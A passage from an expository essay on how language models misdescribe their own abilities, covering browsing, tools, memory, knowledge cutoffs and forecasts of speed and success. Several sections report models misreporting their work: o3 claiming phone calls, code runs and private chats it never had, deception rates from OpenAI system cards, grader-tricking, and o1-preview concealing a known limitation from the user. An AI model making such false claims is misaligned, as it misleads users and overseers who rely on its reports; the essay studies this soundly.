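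A model might also have enough information about itself to recognise its own writing. Blandfort and Pawar cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which models did this better than chance, but the ten models in *Know Thyself?* rarely did. Even a model that succeeds might only be recognising its style from examples in its training text, as a reader recognises a favourite novelist.

Better introspection might eventually help a model judge its own skill, such as whether it can translate a particular sentence, but the model could not use introspection to find out whether the operator has connected a search tool.

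## False claims and false denials about browsing, tools and memory

The operator can look up whether a language model has a search tool, so the model's statements about what it can access are among the easiest of its self-reports to check. Some of the documented errors probably come from old text about AI assistants. Others look more like imitation of human writers, or arise because the model lacks information about the current session.

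### Browsing

In March 2023, ChatGPT could not open web pages. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) tested it in *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet* by making up four web addresses for Ars Technica articles about Taylor Swift and asking for a summary of each. ChatGPT declined two whose addresses mentioned a panda, saying the articles were fictional. It declined a third, about science education and dated March 2023, because it took that month to be in the future. When Willison changed the year to 2021, it produced a summary that included a tweet by Swift and a science teachers' conference.

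ChatGPT had only the words in the web address to work from. An outdated self-model is an unlikely cause, because the chatbots described in writing from before its training mostly couldn't read links either. Imitation of human writers is more likely. People who summarise an article online have usually read it, so a model learns to answer a request for a summary with a summary.

Willison also gave ChatGPT a link to a Google document that anyone with the link could open. It replied that it could not access the document and asked for the text or "a publicly accessible link". The denial was true, but the request for a link was misleading because no link would have worked. A colleague without permission to open the document would have asked for the same thing. Šekrst's counts show how common "I don't have access" is in ordinary web text.

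GPT-4, then in preview, was inconsistent. When Willison asked it to list the processors on a Microsoft page, it said it couldn't access live websites. When he gave it the invented 2021 address, it said Swift had written an opinion piece for Ars Technica. He couldn't find a pattern in when it refused and when it made something up. As with OLMo 2's answers about consciousness, this inconsistency is evidence against a stored belief.

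ChatGPT could not falsely deny that it could browse until OpenAI gave it a way to, and the company began testing a browsing mode a few weeks after Willison's post. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *ChatGPT Plus not accessing the internet*, one commenter blamed the age of the training text, writing that the model's knowledge ended in April 2023, before ChatGPT had any browsing. Willison's dates suggest that browsing arrived slightly earlier. But a model whose training text ended that April would still have seen months of statements that ChatGPT could not browse, and hardly any that it could. Staleness is therefore a plausible explanation, although the commenter was guessing.

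For Virtualization Review's *Knowledge Cutoff Dates and Internet Search Abilities of Top Online AI Models* (May 2024), a journalist asked six chatbots whether they could search the internet. Google's Gemini, the successor to its chatbot Bard, replied that it "can't directly search the internet in the same way a web browser would". A year earlier, *Don’t trust AI to talk accurately about itself* (Willison, 2023) had described Bard as able to consult Google's search index. If Gemini could still do that, its reply was misleading, even though consulting an index isn't quite the same as using a browser. The article doesn't report testing what Gemini could do, so this is only a probable false denial. Either old text about chatbots or dialogues that Google chose for post-training could explain it.

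Anthropic's assistant Claude gave the journalist a flat denial, which the article doesn't dispute. Anthropic has since added a search tool, but the denial is still online, so a later model that has the tool could learn it.

### Running code and using other tools

In 2025, the research lab Transluce studied a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 that claimed to have run code it could not run. *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, a post by the blogger thezvi, collects some of the similar fabrications that users reported. One user asked about the chances of an alternate candidate for a Fulbright scholarship, and o3 listed private chats and in-person question sessions among its sources. Another was looking for a place to get oatmeal, and o3 claimed to have made several phone calls in eight seconds.

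Old descriptions of assistants are a poor explanation for these claims, because those descriptions would have led o3 to deny that it could telephone anyone. The wording probably comes from imitating people, who write online about code they have run, calls they have made and conversations they have had. Post-training may have reinforced this wording. In its GPT-5 system card (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI suggests that models can learn to be overconfident or to trick their graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

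The card also reports how often replies were deceptive in three tests (see table). OpenAI calls a reply deceptive when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, even if there was no intent to mislead.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle such as missing network access | 47% | 17% |
| Questions that require browsing, with the browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% |
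| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |

The test with missing images shows most clearly that a model can overclaim without having a stale self-model. Early chat assistants could not see images, so a model that relied on old descriptions would have denied being able to see a chart. Instead, o3 usually answered as if the chart were there. Questions about a chart normally come with one, and o3 apparently did not detect that the chart was missing.

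OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on impossible tasks of the same three kinds and rewarded it for admitting it could not do them, so the large improvement may not extend to unfamiliar situations. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of questions designed by outside researchers, many of which have no proper answer. GPT-5 Thinking declined 53 per cent of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44 per cent for o3.

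The tests also created conditions unusually likely to elicit deception. In conversations representative of ordinary use, OpenAI's automatic monitor flagged about 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's as deceptive. These figures cover every kind of deception, including failures to cite sources. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, had the new model replace the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. It concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to make such behaviour much more common.

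A model can also make a false claim after writing down the correct information. According to The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving*, OpenAI researchers asked an earlier model, o1-preview, for a brownie recipe with online references. In its chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, o1-preview wrote that it couldn't access web addresses, but it did not tell the user. A more current self-description would not have helped, because the model had already produced an accurate one.

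### Benchmarks with missing tools and failed tools

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) describes two tests for invented tool use and argues that training models to reason better makes them invent tools more often. In one test, the model has no tools and gets a question that requires one, such as what time it is. In the other, it has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the question is about the weather. The researchers chose questions that nobody could answer from memory, so a model that gives an answer must have invented it.

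*ToolFailBench* (2026) covers a wider range of errors. It records whether a model skips a tool it needs, ignores the result, invents a result, or uses a tool unnecessarily. The best of 19 models avoided all four errors in 86 per cent of cases. Its failures in the other 14 per cent could include unnecessary searches as well as invented results.

Some invented results depend on the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which 13 models had gone wrong and found fabricated tool use in anywhere from 0 to 42.5 per cent of a model's runs. The researchers traced much of this to the following sequence:

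1. The model wrote a request to use a tool.
2. It did not stop there, but went on to write a final answer in the same output.
3. The software looked for a final answer first, found one, and ended the run without using the tool.
4. The user received the result that the model had expected the tool to give.

Among the proprietary models, this happened in 462 of the 469 faulty runs without a tool call. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, made tool calls in 61 per cent of runs with this software, but in 93.5 per cent when the researchers used the same weights with the model's built-in format for tool requests. The model could make this mistake without a false belief about its tools, just by continuing to write before the result arrived.

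A failed tool can also lead to a false denial. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), models had to use a tool to look up an exact value, but the researchers made the tool return unusable output. Some replies invented a value or treated missing data as zero. Others gave no value and blamed a policy, missing permissions or a lack of ability, though nothing in the tool's description supported these explanations. These denials of access were false because the model had just used the tool.

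That denial would look to the user just like one learned from old training text, but these models had evidence of the failure in their input, and old text need not have played any part. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named something the model could report instead of an answer also reduced dishonest replies about tenfold. This suggests that many of the models could recognise the failure but did not treat reporting it as an acceptable reply.

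### Memory across conversations

Many users overestimate what a chatbot remembers. Willison's *Misconceptions about large language models* lists the idea that ChatGPT remembers everything people say to it. A chatbot's replies can encourage this mistake. When a journalist from Virtualization Review asked Gemini how often its training data was updated, it replied that it was "constantly learning" and that Google's models could learn through exposure to user interactions.

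A company may use conversations to train its next model, but this doesn't update the model used in those conversations. Gemini's mistake most likely came from general text about how Google improves its AI, since the reply described "Google AI models" as a group and included nothing specific to Gemini.

When o3 cited private chats, it was also making a false claim about memory. OpenAI's GPT-5 card says that o3 sometimes "fabricate[d] prior experiences". No assistant had ever had access to these experiences, so o3's claims about them can't have come from an accurate record of an earlier assistant.

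A model trained on text from before developers added memory features would be more likely to deny having a memory, even when software has put notes from last week into its input. A model might also be unable to tell whether it has a memory feature. If the feature hasn't saved anything yet and the system prompt doesn't mention it, the model's input is the same as it would be without the feature.

### Work between messages

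A chat model normally computes only while it is producing a reply. If it promises a report in an hour, nothing will happen during that hour unless other software starts a task. The blog post *GPT-5.2 "Thinking" Architecture* (2025) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 on a model "claiming to do work in the background when no work was occurring". The post also mentions a deception rate of 1.6 per cent, but that figure covers all kinds of deception, not just false claims about background work.

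The obvious explanation is that models imitate human writers. People often promise in office emails to look into something and report back, and they usually keep working after they send the email. Text about early chatbots would not have taught a model to expect that it could keep working after sending a message.

Developers can tell a model not to make such promises. A web page titled *GPT-5.2 Thinking* presents a text as that model's system prompt, though OpenAI has not confirmed it. The text includes a statement that the model is "incapable of performing work asynchronously or in the background" and an instruction never to ask the user to wait. If the prompt is genuine, OpenAI thought the model needed correcting. The correction applies only where the model can't run background tasks, so an operator who connected the same model to software that runs jobs overnight would have to delete those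 lines.

### The same weights in four deployments

According to the GPT-5 card, browsing is on by default in ChatGPT, but many requests from other companies' software don't use it. Suppose an operator can also switch memory on or off. The same weights then run in four kinds of deployment, and the model could have learned any of four fixed statements about search and memory.

| Fixed statement | Search and memory | Search only | Memory only | Neither |
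|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can search and I remember earlier conversations" | Right | Wrong about memory | Wrong about search | Wrong about both |
| "I can search but I don't remember earlier conversations" | Wrong about memory | Right | Wrong about both | Wrong about search |
| "I can't search but I remember earlier conversations" | Wrong about search | Wrong about both | Right | Wrong about memory |
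| "I can't search and I don't remember earlier conversations" | Wrong about both | Wrong about search | Wrong about memory | Right |

Each statement is right in one of four deployments. If an operator could switch five features on or off, there would be 32 possible deployments, and a fixed statement about all five features would be right in only one.

The model could be right in more than a quarter of its conversations, because some deployments have many more users than others. If 70 per cent of conversations had both search and memory, a model that always claimed to have both would be right 70 per cent of the time. Training on users' ratings might then reinforce the claim, even though it would mislead users in the other 30 per cent.

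More recent training text would not solve this problem. Even if the developer described this exact model on the day of its release, the description would still be wrong in three of the four deployments. An error about access can therefore look like staleness when the description was up to date but written for another deployment.

Training could instead teach the model a rule, such as "say that you can search if your input lists a search tool". The rule would work in all four deployments, but only if the operator's tool list was present and correct.

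### Claimed and effective knowledge cutoffs

A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model has no training text. It depends on the weights, unlike access to a search tool, so it is the same in all four deployments. In principle, a developer could teach a model the right date once for all of them. But in 2024 Claude told Virtualization Review's journalist that it had no specific cutoff date. After the article appeared, when asked another question, it gave August 2023.

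Willison explains that models have little information about their own training because the text they are trained on was written before they existed. ChatGPT could answer detailed questions about GPT-3, which people had been writing about for years, but not about its own latest version.

Willison's main example is from 2023, when a user asked Bard where its training data came from. Bard listed Google's internal data, including Gmail, but Google denied having trained it on Gmail. The paper on LaMDA, the model behind Bard, describes a mixture of public conversations, web documents, code and Wikipedia, half of it from public forums. Willison thinks Bard was just completing a sentence plausibly, since "Gmail" naturally follows "Google's internal data". If so, Bard made up the answer, which had never been true of it. Bard could also have searched Google for the answer, but it apparently either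 didn't search or misreported what it found.

Even when a developer gives an accurate cutoff date, a model may rely on much older text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff reported by the developer from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that the model fits best. A model can have different effective cutoffs for different sources.

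To estimate them, the researchers used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log p(token given the tokens before it)]

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A lower number means the text is more familiar or easier to predict.

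The main experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They measured a model's perplexity on the opening 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of the results and averaged the rest.
4. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

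The effective cutoff was March 2020 for Pythia and two other models trained only on the Pile, which matched the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's effective cutoff was around the middle of 2019, although its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in that data came from versions earlier than 2023.

One reason is that a new crawl of the web collects many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The other is that programs that remove duplicates often miss copies that differ slightly. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site from the training data, but their model still fitted the Wikipedia of about January 2020 best because it had learned from copies elsewhere.

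Removing duplicates more thoroughly can make the problem worse. The Pile includes its Wikipedia copy three times by design. A version of Pythia trained without these repetitions had an earlier effective cutoff, because older copies of Wikipedia articles from the wider web made up more of its training text on each topic.

The models in the study are old, and developers may have improved their filtering. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), from the institute that developed OLMo, still warns that a model can repeat outdated facts as if they were current. It quotes Marc Marone, one of the researchers, who said they tried the method on some closed models but could not verify the results without the training data. Perplexity is also an indirect measure, because a model might have the lowest perplexity on the wording of a 2019 article but still give the correct 2023 figure when asked.

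Cheng and colleagues did not study text about AI assistants, but the same process could affect it. For example, Willison wrote in the original title of his 2023 post that ChatGPT "can't access the internet". In August 2024 he changed the title to the past tense and added a note that ChatGPT could now browse. A copy saved before then would lack the correction, and even the corrected page still contains the sentence "I promise you ChatGPT cannot access URLs." A model trained in 2026 could learn the old claim from either version.

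### Outdated knowledge of the world

On 3 January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When the magazine *Wired* asked about the capture hours later, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The model's knowledge cutoff was September 2024, and *Wired* called such answers expected behaviour.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disputed this in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It argued that ChatGPT's answers would always be out of date if the cutoff were the limiting factor. But ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the centre gave it the same prompt on 5 January. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the centre blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching is slow and expensive, so companies use automated systems to decide which questions need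 it, and they don't disclose how these systems work.

This was one repetition of one prompt, so it can't show how often ChatGPT fails to search. News coverage had also grown in the meantime, and OpenAI could have changed how its product decides when to search. But even one correct answer shows that the old training text did not prevent ChatGPT from answering the question.

Outdated knowledge of the world is different from outdated knowledge of oneself. An assistant might believe that Maduro is still in office but know that its information is old and that it can search. Another might have this morning's news in its input and still say that it has no internet access. ChatGPT's false answer was about Venezuela. It would also be evidence of a stale self-model if an outdated belief that it couldn't search had kept ChatGPT from searching, but the Tow Center's explanation doesn't require that belief.

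ChatGPT may also have been wrong about how current its knowledge was. To go from "I have no record of this" to "That didn't happen", it had to treat its knowledge as complete up to the present, which would have been roughly correct in September 2024. Its refusal in 2023 to summarise an article from "the future" suggests a similar mistake, because the article's supposed date was the month in which Willison asked. An assistant whose input doesn't include the date could easily write as if no time had passed since its training.

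Knowing the limit doesn't always prevent the error. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also denied that the capture had happened. It said Maduro was president "as of late 2025", but suggested that any reports to the contrary were probably misinformation.

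## Estimates of speed and success as a test of whether self-knowledge lags

If language models learn about themselves from text about earlier, weaker systems, their mistakes about their own abilities should mostly be underestimates. They should expect to work more slowly and fail more often than they do.

Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a set of coding problems, and the systems described in its training text could solve 40 per cent. If the model relies on those descriptions, it should predict that it will solve about 40 per cent, which is 20 points too low. If its successor can solve 85 per cent but learned from text about systems that could solve 60 per cent, its estimate should be about 25 points too low. With steady progress and a constant delay, the error would stay the same size. A lag predicts that newer models will underrate themselves more only if ability is growing faster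 than before or the text is falling further behind.

Researchers can check this by asking a model for a forecast, letting it do the task, and comparing the two.

### Forecasts for tasks that take seconds

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave four models 68 short tasks, from printing "hello world" to writing a regex engine (software that searches text for patterns). Before each task, the model estimated how many seconds it would need. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and the older GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The other two, both small open models, guessed too low, with median estimates of 0.78 times the actual duration for Qwen3-8B and 0.55 times for OLMo3-7B.

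The OpenAI models' results may not show a lag, although they look like one, including the larger error in the newer model. GPT-5's error depended heavily on its reasoning setting. When Garikaparthi raised the effort from minimal to high, the median ratio of estimated to actual time fell from 7.8 to 3.8 because the replies took longer, and making a model slower shouldn't improve its self-knowledge.

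Qwen3-8B has an optional mode in which it writes out its reasoning first, producing three to five times as much text. Its estimates didn't account for this, and the median ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.59. An estimate that doesn't account for a new way of working resembles a stale self-model, but here it led the model to overestimate its speed.

The models' guesses after each task also seem to have had little to do with their speed. GPT-4o's guesses were 42 seconds for replies that took about 8, GPT-5's were 32 seconds for replies that took 19, and OLMo3-7B's were 30 seconds for replies that took 27. The actual times varied more than threefold, while the guesses ranged only from 30 to 42 seconds. If a model's guesses barely depend on its speed, then its speed mostly determines whether they are too long or too short.

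Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. They were almost always right on random pairs. But on 11 pairs chosen so that the task labelled harder finished sooner, GPT-5 was right only twice. It apparently picked the task that seemed harder, which usually gives the right answer. Several of these pairs differed by less than a second, though, so even a model that could estimate its own speed well might have got some of them wrong.

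### Forecasts for tasks that take minutes or hours

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested newer models on longer tasks. They gave three agents 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, software repairs, web research and automated research. An agent here is a language model combined with software that lets it work in many steps. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Fable 5.1 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

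In one session, the researchers asked the agent how many minutes a task would take it. In a separate session, they gave it the same task without a time limit and measured how long it worked before stopping.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median runtime | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Forecasts that were too long | 83% | 66% | 63% |
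| Average ratio of forecast to runtime | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical miss, in either direction | 3.8× | 2.9× | 2.6× |
| Slope of forecast on runtime | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

The average ratio and the typical miss measure different things. If an agent forecasts double the actual time for one task and half of it for another, the errors cancel and the average ratio is 1, but the typical miss is twofold. (Both figures are geometric means, which treat "twice as long" and "half as long" as equal errors.)

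The slope comes from fitting this line:

log(forecast) = a + b × log(runtime) + error

The slope b is 1 if a task that takes twice as long gets a forecast twice as long, and 0 if the forecast doesn't change with the runtime. The slope doesn't show whether forecasts are accurate, since an agent that always forecast three times the actual runtime would also have a slope of 1.

All three slopes are close to 1, so the agents' forecasts followed the length of the task fairly well on average, despite the identical 15-minute medians. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long throughout.

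Fable and Astra's consistent tendency to overestimate how long tasks will take explains only part of their error. Dividing every Fable forecast by 1.3 would remove the bias, but its typical forecast would still be off by a factor of about two or more. A lag in self-knowledge can explain the bias but not the remaining scatter. Some of that scatter may not reflect poor self-knowledge, because each agent did each task only once and might have taken more or less time on another attempt.

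Astra, the newer OpenAI model, was not more biased than Sol either. Its forecasts were only 1.4 times too long on average. This doesn't show that Astra has better self-knowledge, because its median forecast was the same as Sol's and the error shrank only when Astra took longer over the tasks.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers shows that a good average can be misleading. They asked Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex to rebuild computer programs from scratch, using tasks from the ProgramBench benchmark. Both agents tended to forecast about an hour and a half whatever the task, with slopes of only 0.24 and 0.19. Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 and took 17.5. Opus 4.8's average was closer because its runs happened to last about as long as its usual guess. On its runs of under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's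 on the same tasks.

### Whether models borrow human working times

One explanation for the long forecasts is that models base them on human working times. Training text contains many remarks about how long people take to write a program or an essay, and probably far fewer about how long a language model takes. Garikaparthi argues that models have learned how long tasks take people but can't convert those times into their own, and so predict "human-scale minutes" for tasks that take them seconds.

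If this is right, the error comes from using accurate information about how long people take to estimate how long a language model will take. The information isn't stale, because people still take about as long as they used to.

However, the term "human-scale" fits the short-task forecasts poorly. In Garikaparthi's timing runs, writing a regex engine took about 13 seconds. GPT-5's typical error was a factor of six, which would put its forecast at little more than a minute, while most programmers would need hours. Its forecasts probably weren't estimates of how long a person would take.

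Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested the explanation more directly in a preliminary study with Fable 5 and Sol. In 4,100 fresh sessions, they asked how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates were about four times as long for the human as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only about a tenth, so sensitivity to wording alone doesn't explain the difference. For one very large task, rebuilding the program LuaJIT, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for the human.

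The models therefore don't simply give human durations as their own, but they might start from a human duration and not shorten it enough. Both models' estimates put them no faster than a person on short tasks and roughly ten times as fast on long ones. In the same series of early studies, the forecasts for longer tasks were also closer to the actual runtimes. One would expect this if the models fail to allow for their speed on short tasks.

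The main experiment gives this version less support. If forecasts were much worse for short tasks than for long ones, the slopes should be well below 1, but Fable's was 0.89 and Astra's was above 1. At a slope of 0.89, a model that forecast two minutes for a one-minute task would forecast about 120 minutes for a 100-minute task. Human durations may influence the forecasts, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the main cause.

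### Missing information about elapsed time

The rival explanation is that models lack the information to make these estimates. Garikaparthi points out that a model can't observe how fast it is running. Generating 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a powerful chip, 8 through a company's servers and 20 on a home computer. Some providers also offer the same model at different speeds. Like access to a search tool, speed depends partly on the deployment, so even an up-to-date description of the model might give the wrong figure.

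Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested how missing information affects agents' judgements after a task. They asked each agent how long its finished runs on 23 tasks had taken. The agents were almost exactly right when they had a tool that reported the elapsed time. They still did well without it, because the record of the work contained many clues, such as when files were saved. When the researchers removed these clues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4, and the other two agents' rose to about 2.6.

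This suggests that the agents work out elapsed time from what is in their input and have no independent sense of it. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also removed the models' encrypted reasoning. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions. Without those, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra, even with no clues.

Even with a clock, a model can't predict how long a job will take without some record of how long it took on similar jobs. When Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off one of its estimates had been, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. The later tasks were different, so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement, and individual estimates were still wrong by a factor of two to four. But if one piece of feedback corrected even part of the error, GPT-5 had probably lacked information.

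A model that has a clock may not use it well either. In another part of *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the agents to work for a set time, and all of them could check the time as they worked. Astra missed the requested duration by a typical factor of 1.2 and Fable by 2.9. Astra's forecasts of its own runtimes were also off by a factor of 2.9, which shows that stopping on time and knowing how long a task needs are separate skills.

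Missing information is the better supported of the two explanations, though both could be true. For a model that lacks information about its own speed, the time humans take is an obvious basis for a guess. Old text about AI is a less likely source. Early chat assistants usually answered within seconds, so an agent that relied on descriptions of them should underestimate how long a ten-minute job takes, rather than overestimate it.

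### Forecasts of success

A lag makes a clearer prediction about success, since newer models can solve many problems that older ones could not. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python coding tasks in one attempt. They warned the models that failing after predicting success would have very serious consequences. The models then attempted the tasks in a separate step.

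Every model expected to solve more tasks than it did, which is the opposite of what a lag predicts.

Most of the models predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. Barkan and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it solved than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance. A model can score well and still be overconfident, like a student who knows which exam will go worst but expects to pass them all.

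More capable Claude models were consistently less overconfident, but more capable GPT and Llama models were not. The Claude trend could occur without any gain in self-knowledge if every Claude model predicted the same success rate while the more capable ones solved more tasks. But the more capable Claude models also seemed better at telling which tasks they could solve, which a fixed prediction wouldn't explain.

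The researchers turned off hidden reasoning for the experiment, because a reasoning model might otherwise have solved the task before giving its "forecast". The results therefore may not apply to models that can think before they answer.

### Learning from failures

Barkan and colleagues next tested whether models revise their forecasts after failing. In each trial, they offered a model nine coding contracts, one at a time. For each, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had to write the code, and it gained a dollar for success or lost one for failure. Its input included the record of earlier contracts, and the researchers instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

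The researchers built 512 sequences from 271 tasks that all the original models could solve and 193 that none of them could, so that a model could succeed on half of the contracts on average. (They replaced some tasks for two models released later.) A model couldn't have known this at the start, so a first estimate above 50 per cent may have been reasonable. It is more telling that every model's average estimate was still above 50 per cent at the ninth contract.

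GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, which in the precision formula means it gave its failures almost no weight. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates a little but became much more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half. Its profits rose because it now declined the contracts that looked least promising. It had some ability to tell the tasks apart from the start, and that ability didn't improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, mainly by accepting less work.

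All the models' decisions were roughly consistent with the estimates they gave, so their overconfidence led them to accept work they couldn't do.

In the last experiment, the models worked on 499 longer software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. After every action, they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the problem. But all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

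### Later results on overconfidence

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on 100 repairs from SWE-bench Pro, another set of software problems. One agent tried to fix the software, then a second agent running on the same model judged whether the fix was correct.

| Model | Predicted success after the attempt | Actual success |
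|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Across all the methods the researchers tried, only 11 per cent of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30 per cent, while 62 per cent of the estimates for failed repairs were 70 per cent or higher. If these models had underrated themselves, they should have doubted successful repairs more often.

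The overconfidence seems more likely to arise because a wrong repair can look right than simply because models favour their own work. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own repairs 23 points higher than another model's, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own, and both were overconfident whether they judged their own repairs or another model's. In one case, an agent that had seen only the problem estimated a 45 per cent chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, while an agent that saw the finished but faulty repair estimated 82 per cent. Telling agents to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points.

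Unlike the Sonnet models in the earlier study, these agents became less confident as the work went on. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58 per cent when the work was a quarter done to 17 per cent when it was three quarters done, which was below its actual success rate. But its confidence fell slightly more on the repairs that eventually succeeded, so it wasn't detecting failures. The studies' results may differ because of how they asked for estimates. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent review the unfinished work and told it to consider whether there were signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work.

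The wording of the question also matters when models judge their own answers. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 38 kinds of task, from coding to understanding people. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with other qualities such as its ability and the effort involved. Confidence ratings were persistently too high. Effort ratings were less optimistic and often predicted mistakes better, especially on tasks that needed reasoning.

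It isn't clear what "effort" means for a language model, and the ratings may reflect only how hard the task looks. But if a model seems more or less overconfident depending on which word the question uses, its answers probably don't all come from one stored estimate of its ability.

### Too slow and too successful in the same runs

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had GPT-5.5 rebuild programs for ProgramBench and asked it to forecast its working time at the start and score its work out of 100 at the end. It predicted about four times its actual working time and overrated its results by about 20 points on average. If it had relied on a description of a weaker system, it should have underrated its results as well as overestimated its working time.

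Stopping too soon could explain both of GPT-5.5's errors, since it would then have finished ahead of its forecast and left more work undone than it reported. Other results in *AgentTime* make this less likely as a general explanation. When the researchers asked agents to work about 16 times as long on the same task, the score stayed the same on nearly two thirds of tasks and rose on only about a quarter. But these agents were newer and mostly did other kinds of task, so early stopping might still explain GPT-5.5's errors.

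Opus 5 is the clearest case of a model underrating its finished work. On ProgramBench it usually scored itself too low, typically by more than 10 points, and it gave itself 86 for runs that earned 99.5 and 96.7. Opus 4.8, which is older and much weaker, overrated itself, often giving itself about 80 even when its work was poor. Opus 5's low estimates could reflect a lag in self-knowledge, but if both models tend to give scores in the eighties, the weaker one will overrate itself and the stronger one will underrate itself anyway. On one task where the work had gone badly, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed about 70, when the real scores were 7 and 14.5.

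A general lag in self-knowledge doesn't fit the evidence. The leading commercial models mostly overestimate how long they will take, as a lag might suggest, but they also mostly overestimate how often they will succeed.

A stronger bias could still hide a smaller lag. Suppose that the systems described in a model's training text solved 40 per cent of a set of problems, and that general overconfidence adds 30 points to the model's forecast. If the model predicts 70 per cent and solves 60, it will look overconfident even though its outdated information understates its ability by 20 points. To find such a lag, researchers would have to give the same tasks to several successive versions of a model and check whether each rise in success appears in the forecasts only a version or two later.

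## How far the comparison between patients and language models holds

Even if researchers found such a lag, it might not be the same kind of error as a patient's belief that a paralysed arm can still move. A self-model is stale if its description accurately described its source, the ability has since changed, the description has not been updated, and reports still rely on it. The table applies these four conditions to two kinds of patient and three language-model cases.

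| Case | Accurate of its source? | Has the ability changed? | Still unrevised? | Do reports draw on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient unaware of paralysis | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Disputed |
| Patient with memory loss, such as K.R. | Probably | Yes, according to relatives | Yes | Probably |
| Description inherited from earlier systems | Yes, but of another system | Only from one system to the next | Yes, in the weights | Plausible |
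| Tool added or withdrawn during a conversation | Yes | Yes | Depends on the software | Easy to check |
| Model trained on its own record | Yes, as measured | Yes, as measured | Yes | In part |

The paralysed patient clearly meets the first two conditions. The third holds except during short spells of awareness, which cold water in the ear or criticism can bring on. The fourth is hard to establish because nobody recorded what these patients believed about their bodies before the stroke.

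K.R.'s case meets the fourth condition better, because her answers fitted her relatives' account of her earlier personality better than their account of her present one. It meets the first less well, because the relatives relied on memory and she described traits, not abilities. A better test would require measuring the same person before and after the change and seeing which measurement the self-report fits.

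### Descriptions inherited from earlier systems

An assistant that denies having a search tool because early assistants lacked one is repeating something that was true of them but never of itself. It is arguably applying a description of other systems to itself, rather than relying on a stale self-model.

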